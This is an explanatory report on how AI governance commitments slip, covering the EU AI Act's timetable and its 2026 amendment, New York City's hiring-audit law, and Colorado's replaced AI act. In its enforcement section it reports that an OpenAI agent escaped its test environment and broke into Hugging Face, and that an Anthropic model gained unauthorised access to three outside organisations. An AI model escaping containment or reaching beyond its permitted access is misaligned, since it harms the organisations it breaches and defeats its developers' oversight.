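# How often AI governance commitments slip and what planners should assume

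## What does it mean for an AI rule or pledge to slip?

Governments and companies have made many commitments about artificial intelligence (AI) in recent years, including laws with start dates, presidential orders, technical work taken on by standards bodies and safety promises published by AI companies. A commitment here is a public statement by a government or company that it will do a specified thing, usually by a date. Slippage is any way in which what happened fell short of the commitment.

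In environmental law, the legal scholar Dan Farber used the term "slippage" in 1999 for the gap between what statutes require and what regulators enforce. *The Paradox of (Eco)Pragmatism* (Grodsky, 2003) summarises negative slippage as lax enforcement, missed deadlines and non-compliance, and positive slippage as regulators working out an alternative to the letter of the statute. Farber gives an example in Legal Planet's *The Implementation Gap*. A part of the US Clean Water Act on toxic chemicals proved unworkable, the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to a more practical approach in a court-approved settlement, and Congress later wrote that approach into the law. A departure from the text can therefore leave people no worse protected, but it still upsets any plan that relied on the original text and date.

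The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found some form of commitment to responsible AI in 128 of 135 governments, and about 200 new frameworks since its first edition. Many of the new frameworks are non-binding, and implementation is uneven.

### From proposal to enforcement

A rule usually starts as a proposal, which a legislature amends and adopts. The law then enters into force, meaning that it legally exists, but its duties bind only from the application date, which can be years later. EASA's *FAQ n.19112*, from the European Union's aviation safety agency, explains that the gap gives authorities and firms time to prepare, and that nobody can enforce the obligations until the application date. A news report that a law is "in force" may therefore describe a law that no company has to comply with yet.

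The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply from different dates, listed in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and duties for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, applied from August 2025. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in a listed sensitive area such as hiring or as a safety part of a regulated product, to December 2027 and August 2028.

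Laws of this kind state duties broadly, and technical standards turn them into something an engineer can follow. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a European standard with a special legal status, is legally presumed to comply. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national delegates, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026. The drafting committee attributed the delay to the complexity and novelty of the work, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

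The first of these standards, on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a standard takes legal effect only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and a reference to it has appeared in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates adoption to 12 July 2026 and legal effect to 14 October. The standard was therefore adopted about 15 months after the original deadline, though on time by the revised one, and companies could not rely on it in law until about 18 months after the original deadline.

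Official guidance supplements standards, but it can arrive too late to help. LexisNexis' *EU Commission to publish AI Act guidance on interplay with GDPR* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to start developing guidelines in the third quarter of 2026 on how the Act fits with other EU laws. At the time, core duties were due to apply in August 2026, so companies might have had to comply before receiving the guidance.

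Enforcement comes last, and it needs an authority with legal powers and staff. Duties can bind before those powers exist. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* argued, contrary to widespread reports, that the powers to investigate breaches would not apply in full from August 2025. The gap was deliberate for the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, their providers had to comply from 2 August 2025, but its own powers, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover, began only on 2 August 2026. A gap scheduled by law becomes slippage only if the powers start late or nobody uses them against breaches.

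A rule can fail at any stage from proposal to enforcement. A proposal can die in committee or be vetoed, and amendments can remove duties before adoption. Legislators can postpone or repeal a law that has been adopted but is not yet in force. Standards and guidance can arrive late, and the regulator can start work without inspectors.

### Five kinds of commitment

A law already passed is the hardest commitment to undo, because undoing it takes another law, but even that is not necessarily hard. To change the AI Act's dates, the European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree on the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They did so less than two years after the Act entered into force.

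Delegated work is work that a law leaves to others, such as the standards just described or the detailed rules an agency must write before a statute can operate. The legislature sets the deadline, but a committee that decides by consensus can miss it without anyone having chosen to break a promise.

An executive order is a written directive from a president. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for the US Congress, explains that such orders can have the force of law, but a later president can generally revoke or modify them. A new president can revoke one immediately. FAS's *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* contrasts executive orders with statutes, which no president can repeal alone.

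A promised bill is a government's statement that it will legislate. No legal text exists yet, and the only consequences of breaking the promise are political. Such promises are often too vague to score. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018), a German foundation that tracks coalition agreements, counts a statement as a promise only if it comes with a verifiable test of fulfilment. By that rule, "we will introduce an AI bill this session" is a commitment, but "we will lead the world in safe AI" is not, because nobody could show that it had been broken.

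Company pledges are voluntary, and breaking one carries no legal penalty. In 2023 the White House secured pledges from 15 AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that voluntary measures often lack any way to monitor whether companies carry them out. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the leading laboratories design their own commitments, define the risks these address, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them unilaterally. A company that rewrites a pledge before it becomes inconvenient has not formally broken it, so a fair count has to compare the company's conduct with both the original and the current wording.

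### Four kinds of slippage

Delay means that a measure takes effect after its original date or has been rescheduled to a later one. Dilution means that it takes effect with weaker or narrower duties. Lapse means that it is repealed, withdrawn, vetoed or abandoned before it takes effect. Non-enforcement means that it is formally in force but nobody checks for breaches or penalises them.

A single rule can slip in several ways. Suppose a country passes a Model Testing Act in March 2025. From 1 January 2026, every developer of a large AI model must have an outside laboratory test it before release, and a new inspectorate can fine those that do not. In the autumn of 2025, the legislature moves the date to 1 January 2027 and lets developers run the tests themselves. The Act takes effect on the new date, but by the end of 2028 the inspectorate has read no test reports and fined nobody.

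| Kind of slippage | What happened to the Act | Was it kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | It applied 12 months after the first date | Yes, but late |
| Dilution | Self-testing replaced outside testing | In part |
| Lapse | It survived and took effect | Yes |
| Non-enforcement | Nobody checked or penalised anything | On paper only |

A minister could truthfully call this a promise kept. Somebody whose safety plan needed independent test results during 2026 got nothing from it.

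A real measure can delay some duties, weaken others and add new ones. The regulation that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties also softened a duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure that their employees had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they must take measures to support that understanding. The same regulation banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Recording the regulation only as a weakening or a delay would leave out these bans, and calling it a delay would also leave out the change to the training duty.

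Non-enforcement is the hardest of the four to observe. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish the results and notify candidates. The law took effect on 1 January 2023 and enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports two delays before enforcement began. For that study, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for signs of compliance and found 18 published audits and 13 notices.

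The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the audit rule. The law lets employers judge whether their software falls within its scope, and some may use no such software. Others may have posted an audit that the students did not find. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can measure the rate of compliance but not the rate of non-compliance. Similarly, *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of public records that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 US federal AI requirements, but some of the rest may have been implemented without a public record.

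The New York State Comptroller, an auditor with official access, provided better evidence on the New York law. The Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the staff placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

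### Base rates, and what to count

A base rate is how often something happened among comparable past cases. If 3 of 10 comparable laws arrived late, the base rate of delay is 30%, which is a sensible first guess for the next such law before considering its details. The cases chosen as comparable are called the reference class. For a new AI law in Europe, the reference class might be all AI laws, all EU technology laws, or all EU laws that depend on technical standards. These classes may give different rates, and there is no formula for choosing the right class.

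The unit of counting matters as much. Suppose three laws contain 20 duties between them and cover 50 companies. Two of the laws have one late duty each, and both late duties are general ones that bind the same 45 companies. The share affected by slippage is then two-thirds of the laws, 10% of the duties or 90% of the companies.

| Unit | Affected by delay | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws with at least one late duty | 2 | 3 | 67% |
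| Individual duties | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Companies bound by a late duty | 45 | 50 | 90% |

All three rates are correct. A planner who depends on a particular duty should look at the rate for duties, though even in that rate a trivial filing requirement counts as much as a safety test.

Cases whose outcomes are still open at the time of the count are called censored. If the example also included a Law D whose duties apply in 2028, leaving it out would keep the slip rate for laws at 2 in 3, or 67%. Counting it as kept would lower the rate to 50%, and counting it as slipped would raise it to 75%. Some statistical methods use the fact that a censored case has not slipped so far. A case can also be settled in one respect and open in another. In December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk duties are certainly delayed, but nobody can yet know whether they will lapse or go unenforced.

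### Why headlines mislead

Searching the news is the most common way to find past cases, but it is also the main pitfall, because coverage favours broken promises. Müller (2020), in *Newspapers focus at least twice as much on broken than on fulfilled*, analysed more than 430,000 statements about political promises that 22 British, Irish, Canadian and Australian newspapers printed from 1979 to 2017. Usually, more than 90% of the statements concerned promises that were still open. In the rest, the papers mentioned broken promises 2 to 2.5 times as often as fulfilled ones, and the imbalance grew over the period. Yet earlier research usually finds that parties keep a large share of their pledges.

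Coverage in that proportion would lead a reader to think that 67% to 71% of promises are broken, even if the true figure were 30%. Part of the distortion comes from repetition, since many articles can cover the same broken promise. Counting each promise once would remove that part, but it would still miss the kept promises that no newspaper mentioned. Müller studied election pledges, so the exact ratio may not apply to AI rules, but a duty that takes effect on schedule is hardly more newsworthy than a tax cut delivered on time.

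Public beliefs about whether promises are kept can differ greatly from the record. *Better Than Its Reputation* found that a German coalition government had fulfilled or started on two-thirds of its 296 promises after 18 months, while only one in ten people expected even a large part of such promises to be kept. The gap is wide even allowing that "started" is a generous category and that the final outcomes of many of those promises were not yet known.

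The remedy is to list the commitments first, from statute books, official timetables and the original pledges, and then look up what became of each. Non-enforcement needs separate treatment because here the bias can be towards undercounting. When an agency carries out no inspections, newspapers have no event to report. In New York, a state audit first quantified the problem more than two years after enforcement began.

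## How well has the EU AI Act kept to its timetable?

Slippage in the AI Act is unusually easy to check because the law itself lists most of its dates. *Implementation Timeline* (2024), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, sets out the original deadlines for companies, the 27 member states and the EU's executive, the European Commission. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the wording before and after the July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

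No single timetable is complete. Ropes & Gray's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) includes guidance on reporting serious incidents, due in August 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's list does not. The table combines these sources and groups the many smaller administrative tasks. The institute's *The AI Act* counts 18 of these for member states alone between November 2024 and August 2026. "Unclear" means that the timetables give a deadline but no completion date. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which companies can test AI before selling it.

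| Who | Duty | Original date | Actual or current date | Months moved | Change in substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Obey bans on eight practices | 2 Feb 2025 | 2 Feb 2025 | 0 | None |
| Companies | Train staff in AI | 2 Feb 2025 | 2 Feb 2025 | 0 | Softened in July 2026 |
| Companies | General-purpose models: new ones | 2 Aug 2025 | 2 Aug 2025 | 0 | None |
| Companies | General-purpose models: older ones | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2027 | 0 | None |
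| Companies | Tell people about AI and label its output | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Aug 2026 | 0 | None |
| Companies | Mark AI output from systems already on sale | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2026 | 4 | None |
| Companies | Listed high-risk uses | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Dec 2027 | 16 | More existing systems exempt |
| Companies | AI in regulated products | 2 Aug 2027 | 2 Aug 2028 | 12 | Narrower scope; machinery moved to another law |
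| Companies | Obey new bans on sexual images | None | 2 Dec 2026 | New | Added in July 2026 |
| Companies and users | Existing high-risk systems for public authorities | 2 Aug 2030 | 2 Aug 2030 | 0 | None |
| Operators | AI in large EU IT systems | 31 Dec 2030 | 31 Dec 2030 | 0 | None |
| States | List bodies that protect fundamental rights | 2 Nov 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Their requests for documents now go through AI regulators |
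| States | Appoint AI authorities | 2 Aug 2025 | Many late | Varies | Some supervision moved to the Commission |
| States | Set penalties; report regulators' resources | 2 Aug 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Minor |
| States | Open a regulatory sandbox | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Aug 2027 | 12 | None |
| Commission | Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | 10 Jul 2025 | 2 | None |
| Commission | Incident guidance; first review of the bans | 2 Aug 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | None |
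| Commission | Guidelines on what counts as high-risk | 2 Feb 2026 | Probably late | Unclear | None |
| Commission | Template for monitoring plans | 2 Feb 2026 | 2 Sep 2027 | 19 | Binding act became guidance |
| Commission | Start enforcing general-purpose rules | 2 Aug 2026 | 2 Aug 2026 | 0 | None |
| Commission | Later reviews of the Act | 2028 to 2031 | Unchanged | 0 | None |

Six of the Act's duties for companies were originally due to start before December 2026. Four started on time, the marking duty for existing systems started four months late, and the most demanding of the six, which covers listed high-risk uses, was postponed by 16 months. Public bodies did worse, as governments and the Commission were late in most known cases where they had to produce something by a deadline. Dates that took effect by law alone held unless legislators changed them.

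### The two high-risk dates

The high-risk duties apply from one date to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, exam marking and border control. They apply from a different date to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

The original Article 113, which can still be read in Osborne Clarke's copy, set 2 August 2027 as the date for AI in products, so the delay for products is 12 months. Summaries often give 2 August 2026 as the original date for all high-risk duties, including those for products, which makes the delay look like 24 months. The preamble to the amendment also gives that date for the high-risk duties as a whole, which may explain the mistake.

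The new dates also change which systems have to comply. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The amendment moves that cut-off from 2 August 2026 to the new application dates. According to its preamble, selling a single unit before the cut-off also exempts later units of the same type and model.

Suppose a company launches a CV-screening tool in March 2027. Under the old timetable, it would have had to meet all the high-risk duties from the first sale. Because the new timetable delays those duties by 16 months, the company can still sell the same tool in 2029 without meeting them. This exemption is permanent for private-sector systems that stay the same. Software that changes a lot will lose it, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

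Some of the product rules also became narrower. A component used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Act's main high-risk regime no longer covers machinery, and the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 which of the Act's duties to limit where a product law already gives equal protection. Whether these changes dilute the Act depends on rules the Commission has not yet written.

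### How the amendment passed

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls the date change a "stop the clock" mechanism. BILL's *legislative alert* says the high-risk duties would have applied after a Commission decision, or from fallback dates if no decision came. The decision was meant to confirm that standards and other support were ready. The final law dropped this trigger and fixed the dates at the fallbacks, December 2027 and August 2028.

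A timeline on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' briefings, dates the first draft report in the European Parliament to 9 February 2026. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 13 March, and Parliament voted on 26 March. The two then negotiated a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. They had expected a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over the Act's list of product laws delayed it. SAIG, a website with guidance on the Act, dates the political agreement to 7 May.

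Accounts of the adoption date differ because the last stage had several steps. According to the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the date in its title. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

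The process took about eight months and ended six days before the original high-risk duties were due to apply. Until late July, a longer dispute over product law could have kept the August deadline in place. Companies had to either prepare for a deadline that would probably move or rely on a change that was not yet law.

### Standards, the code, guidelines and authorities

The postponement followed a series of late deliveries by the bodies responsible for preparing for the Act's implementation. The clearest case is the harmonised standards, which were originally due in April 2025. By mid-October 2026, about 18 months later, only the standard on quality management had legal effect.

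The original plan gave companies about 15 months between the deadline for the standards and the start of the duties for listed high-risk uses. Without the postponement, the first standard would have become legally usable ten weeks after those duties began. Now that the duties start in December 2027, companies have more than 13 months to work with that standard, close to the time originally planned.

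The remaining standards are further behind. They would have had to be usable by September 2026 to give companies 15 months before December 2027. For AI in products, the equivalent date is May 2027. The amendment also requires the Commission to request further standards that let a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and a product-safety law together. It sets no deadline for these beyond "without undue delay".

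The code of practice for general-purpose models was late by much less. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet the Act's duties on those models. The Act required it by 2 May 2025, and the Commission published it ten weeks late, on 10 July. According to the law firm Arendt's timeline, *AI Act*, the Commission and the board of member states' representatives confirmed on 1 August that the code was adequate. The duties applied the next day.

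Companies therefore had 23 days with the final code instead of three months. The delay mattered less than it might have, because the Commission could not impose fines on model providers until August 2026. The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no code could be finalised by 2 August 2025, but the code was finished before then.

The Commission also had to publish guidelines on how to tell whether a system is high-risk. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* gives the deadline as 2 February 2026. The template for monitoring plans, which set out how a provider will monitor a system after selling it, was due the same day. The amendment postponed the template by 19 months but did not change the deadline for the guidelines. Its preamble, signed five months after that deadline, cites the "delayed availability" of guidance as a reason for postponing the duties. So the guidelines were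 probably late, but it is unclear by how much.

Member states were due to have national authorities in place by 2 August 2025. The preamble confirms that there were delays but doesn't name countries. A marketing page from Klarvo, a company that sells compliance software, gives a rough guide to their extent. It says that at least 12 of the 27 member states (44%) missed the deadline, and that Finland was the first country with fully operational enforcement, from 1 January 2026. If that is right, no member state had a fully working system by the deadline.

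### What began on time

The first bans took effect on schedule in February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists eight banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. According to Arendt, the official guidelines on the bans are dated 4 February, two days after companies had to comply with the bans. The Act set no deadline for the guidelines, so the timing was inconvenient but not a missed commitment.

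Penalties for breaching the bans were always scheduled to start later, in August 2025. They are the highest in the Act. The original text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The duties on general-purpose models also began on time, in August 2025. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* notes that parts of the AI industry had heavily criticised the Act in the preceding weeks. Models that pose "systemic risk" carry extra duties. Their providers must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and attack, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The amendment did not postpone these duties, which matter more to a plan concerned with the most capable AI than the rules on CV-screening tools do.

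The transparency rules followed on 2 August 2026. Companies' duties include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system and labelling deepfakes. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by the law firm COBALT, reports that the Commission had published guidelines and that a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content was available. Providers must also mark synthetic sound, images, video and text. According to the legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers of systems already on the market had four extra months to comply with this duty, until 2 December 2026. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the extension did not cover the other transparency duties.

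### What became stricter

The amendment, often described as a postponement, also created the bans on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material. While the Council of the EU was working on its position, Spain proposed adding a prohibited practice. In comments included in a Council document, Belgium supported the aim but warned that the addition should not delay the rest of the amendment.

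A provider breaks the bans if it sells a system intended to produce such material. It also breaks them if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without major technical changes and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Anyone who uses a system to make such material also breaks them. The ban on sexual images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented.

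The new bans applied from 2 December 2026, less than five months after the presidents signed the regulation. By comparison, the Act's duties for listed high-risk uses will apply more than three years after the Act entered into force. The same legislators set both timetables, so they can make EU law apply quickly when they want to.

The amendment also expanded the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the model's developer, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. In those cases it can enter premises in the EU, copy records, order companies to give it access to their systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

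The AI Office will need staff to use these powers. The amendment requires the office to have adequate resources, but makes this subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure. A notice on the Future of Life Institute's timeline advertised 40 new enforcement posts at the office.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, described the change as the end of a grace period. Under the Act's original text, the Commission can request documents and information and, if these are insufficient, have the model evaluated. It can then ask the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply.

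The AI Office took the first of these steps quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, says that more than 30 providers received requests, but this number needs confirmation from a stronger source. The post describes two strands, one on the security and risks of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency.

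OpenAI and Anthropic were two of the recipients. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent its requests after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

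Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the first real test of the rules, and its outcome is uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Commission could argue that it does, because the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. A company could answer that the Act regulates models on the EU market and that an internal test falls outside it.

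The only enforcement reported in the first four months is the Commission's requests for information. It is too early to expect much more, because an investigation requires preliminary findings and a hearing. The requests show that enforcement has begun in practice, but not whether the Commission will fine a large AI company or restrict a model.

### Did the postponement repair the schedule or only buy time?

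In the amendment's preamble, the legislators say that delays in producing standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities had jeopardised the effective start of the high-risk duties, and that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs unjustifiably. A company that designed its own method of compliance in 2026 might have had to redo the work when the standards arrived.

The argument is most convincing for systems that need an outside assessment before sale, because a manufacturer cannot obtain one until an authority has approved an assessment body. But most of those systems are products, and the original Act did not apply the high-risk duties to them until August 2027. For most listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, the missing standards made compliance harder and riskier, but it was still possible because harmonised standards are optional.

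The postponement also covered duties that do not depend on engineering standards, such as the requirement that certain users of high-risk systems assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights. The AI Office must give them a questionnaire to make this easier, but they could do the assessment without one. A narrower amendment could have postponed only the technical requirements and let such duties begin in August 2026.

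Companies received extra time because public authorities and standards bodies were late. The preamble lists "common specifications" among the missing items, a substitute that the Commission itself can issue when standards fail to appear. The extension also had other motives. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) begins with competitiveness and lighter burdens on people, businesses and administrations.

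On balance, the old schedule needed to change. On 2 August 2026, companies would have faced the duties for listed high-risk uses without any legally usable standards and with some national authorities not yet in place. The case is weaker for postponing every high-risk duty and for the exact length of the delay. The preamble says the new dates give the necessary time to adapt, but it does not tie the 16-month delay to any estimate of when the remaining standards will be ready.

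The fixed dates could recreate the original problem. Under the Commission's proposal, the duties could have started early if the support was ready. Under the final law, they start in December 2027 whether or not the support is ready. This gives companies certainty, but legislators could again face requests for more time.

Several supporting documents are due only shortly before that date. The Commission must publish guidelines for makers of regulated products by 1 August 2027 and guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed uses begin. Existing product-assessment bodies have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act. If the standards and guidance arrive during 2027, the postponement will appear to have fixed the timetable. The preamble says that the Commission should have its support measures ready in time "to avoid further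 delays", but the regulation sets no penalty if it does not.

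## What became of American AI laws and executive orders?

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. States have passed most of the binding rules, and presidents have directed federal agencies through executive orders. Some states delayed or rewrote their laws before they took effect. Federal agencies mostly met the deadlines in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

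### How Colorado postponed and then replaced its AI law

In May 2024, Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first US law to place broad duties on companies that make or use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The duties were to take effect on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but publicly invited legislators to revise it, as LexBlog notes.

Governor Jared Polis called a special session in August 2025 to amend the Colorado AI Act. Duball's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* reports that lawmakers could not agree on changes to the duties and only moved the start date to 30 June 2026. StateScoop reported that they wanted the extra five months to revise the law.

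Polis released a proposal in March 2026, but with two weeks of the regular session left, nobody had introduced a bill based on it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that Senate Bill 26-189 was introduced on 1 May, passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and became law on 14 May. The new law repealed the 2024 act and set a start date of 1 January 2027, 11 months after the original one.

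The 2024 act counts as lapsed because none of its duties ever took effect, but the state's wider commitment to regulate automated decisions survived in a later, weaker form. Counting laws gives one lapse and one new commitment whose outcome is still open, while counting duties gives several lapses and several delays.

The table compares the main duties, based on a law firm's summary, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026), and Duball's report.

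| Duty in the 2024 act | What the 2026 act did |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI | Removed it |
| Run a risk management programme | Removed it |
| Assess each system's impact every year | Removed it |
| Notify the attorney general about discrimination | Removed it |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Removed it, though a separate law covers chatbots |
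| Give business customers documentation about the system | Kept it, for systems marketed for such decisions |
| Notify people before using AI in a decision about them | Kept it, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Kept it, with a 30-day deadline |
| Let people correct their data | Kept it |
| Let people ask for a human review | Kept it, where "commercially reasonable" |

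Suppose a landlord uses software to score prospective tenants. Under the 2024 act, the landlord would have had to check the software for discrimination and assess its impact every year. Under the 2026 act, the landlord has to tell applicants about the software, explain a rejection and offer a review by a trained person with the authority to reverse it. The remaining duties help applicants after a rejection, while most of the deleted ones would have required the landlord to look for discrimination beforehand.

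The new act also exempts more organisations. Health providers covered by federal privacy law are exempt from most duties except when they make employment decisions, and insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithmic discrimination count as compliant. State Senator Robert Rodriguez, who wrote the 2024 act and led work on its replacement, said of the new bill, "It's not as comprehensive and I am not happy with that."

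Some provisions became stricter. The 2024 act covered only systems that infer something from their inputs, but the new one can cover simpler software, such as a program that checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range. It also voids contract terms that make another company pay for a firm's own discriminatory use of the technology. The legislature passed a separate chatbot law in the same month. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* says that from January 2027 chatbot operators must estimate users' ages, tell users they are talking to an AI and have a procedure for responding to suicidal users.

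### The xAI lawsuit and the pause on enforcement

On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 act, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. xAI argued that the act violated developers' freedom of speech by forcing them to build the state's views on diversity into their products.

The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, such as racial groups, but exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

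Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, did not fight for the June start date. He had already promised not to enforce the act until the legislative session was over and any resulting rules were complete, according to Privacy World's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall*. Two months before the duties were to take effect, he had not begun to write those rules. The act would therefore have started without enforcement even if the legislature had kept the June date.

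The two sides and the Justice Department then asked the court for a formal pause, which it granted on 27 April. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise not to enforce the act against xAI, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) is broader. It bars Weiser from opening investigations or taking other enforcement action over any violations of the act, not just xAI's, and also covers any replacement passed in the same session.

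After Weiser adopts final rules, xAI has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would block enforcement while the case continues. The pause covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

If Weiser adopts the rules on 15 December 2026, xAI files on 12 January and the court rules on 1 March, the state could act only on violations from 16 March onwards, even if it wins. Until 2030, the state must also usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. An ordinary case could therefore start no earlier than mid-May, more than four months after the duties begin.

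The new act removed the discrimination duties at the centre of the lawsuit, which makes many of xAI's claims moot, according to the National Law Review. But the order does not specify what happens to the pause if xAI never files its request. Enforcement was still suspended in October 2026, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

The rules are running close to the deadline. Weiser's office filed a draft on 11 August and planned to circulate a revised version by 23 September. The revised draft is dated 6 October, 13 days late, according to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The final rules are due by 1 January 2027, the day the duties start, so companies may have even less time to prepare with them than EU companies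 had with the code of practice for general-purpose models.

The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the duties taking effect. Weiser's office offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw points out that such a statement does not bind future decisions. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date.

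Federal pressure explains only part of the outcome. Polis invited changes in 2024, and the first postponement came four months before Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Polis also proposed dropping the bias audits before the lawsuit. These dates fit LexBlog's interpretation that business pressure and the governor's working group shaped the new act, while federal pressure sped up its passage and strengthened the case for narrowing it.

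### State laws that started on time

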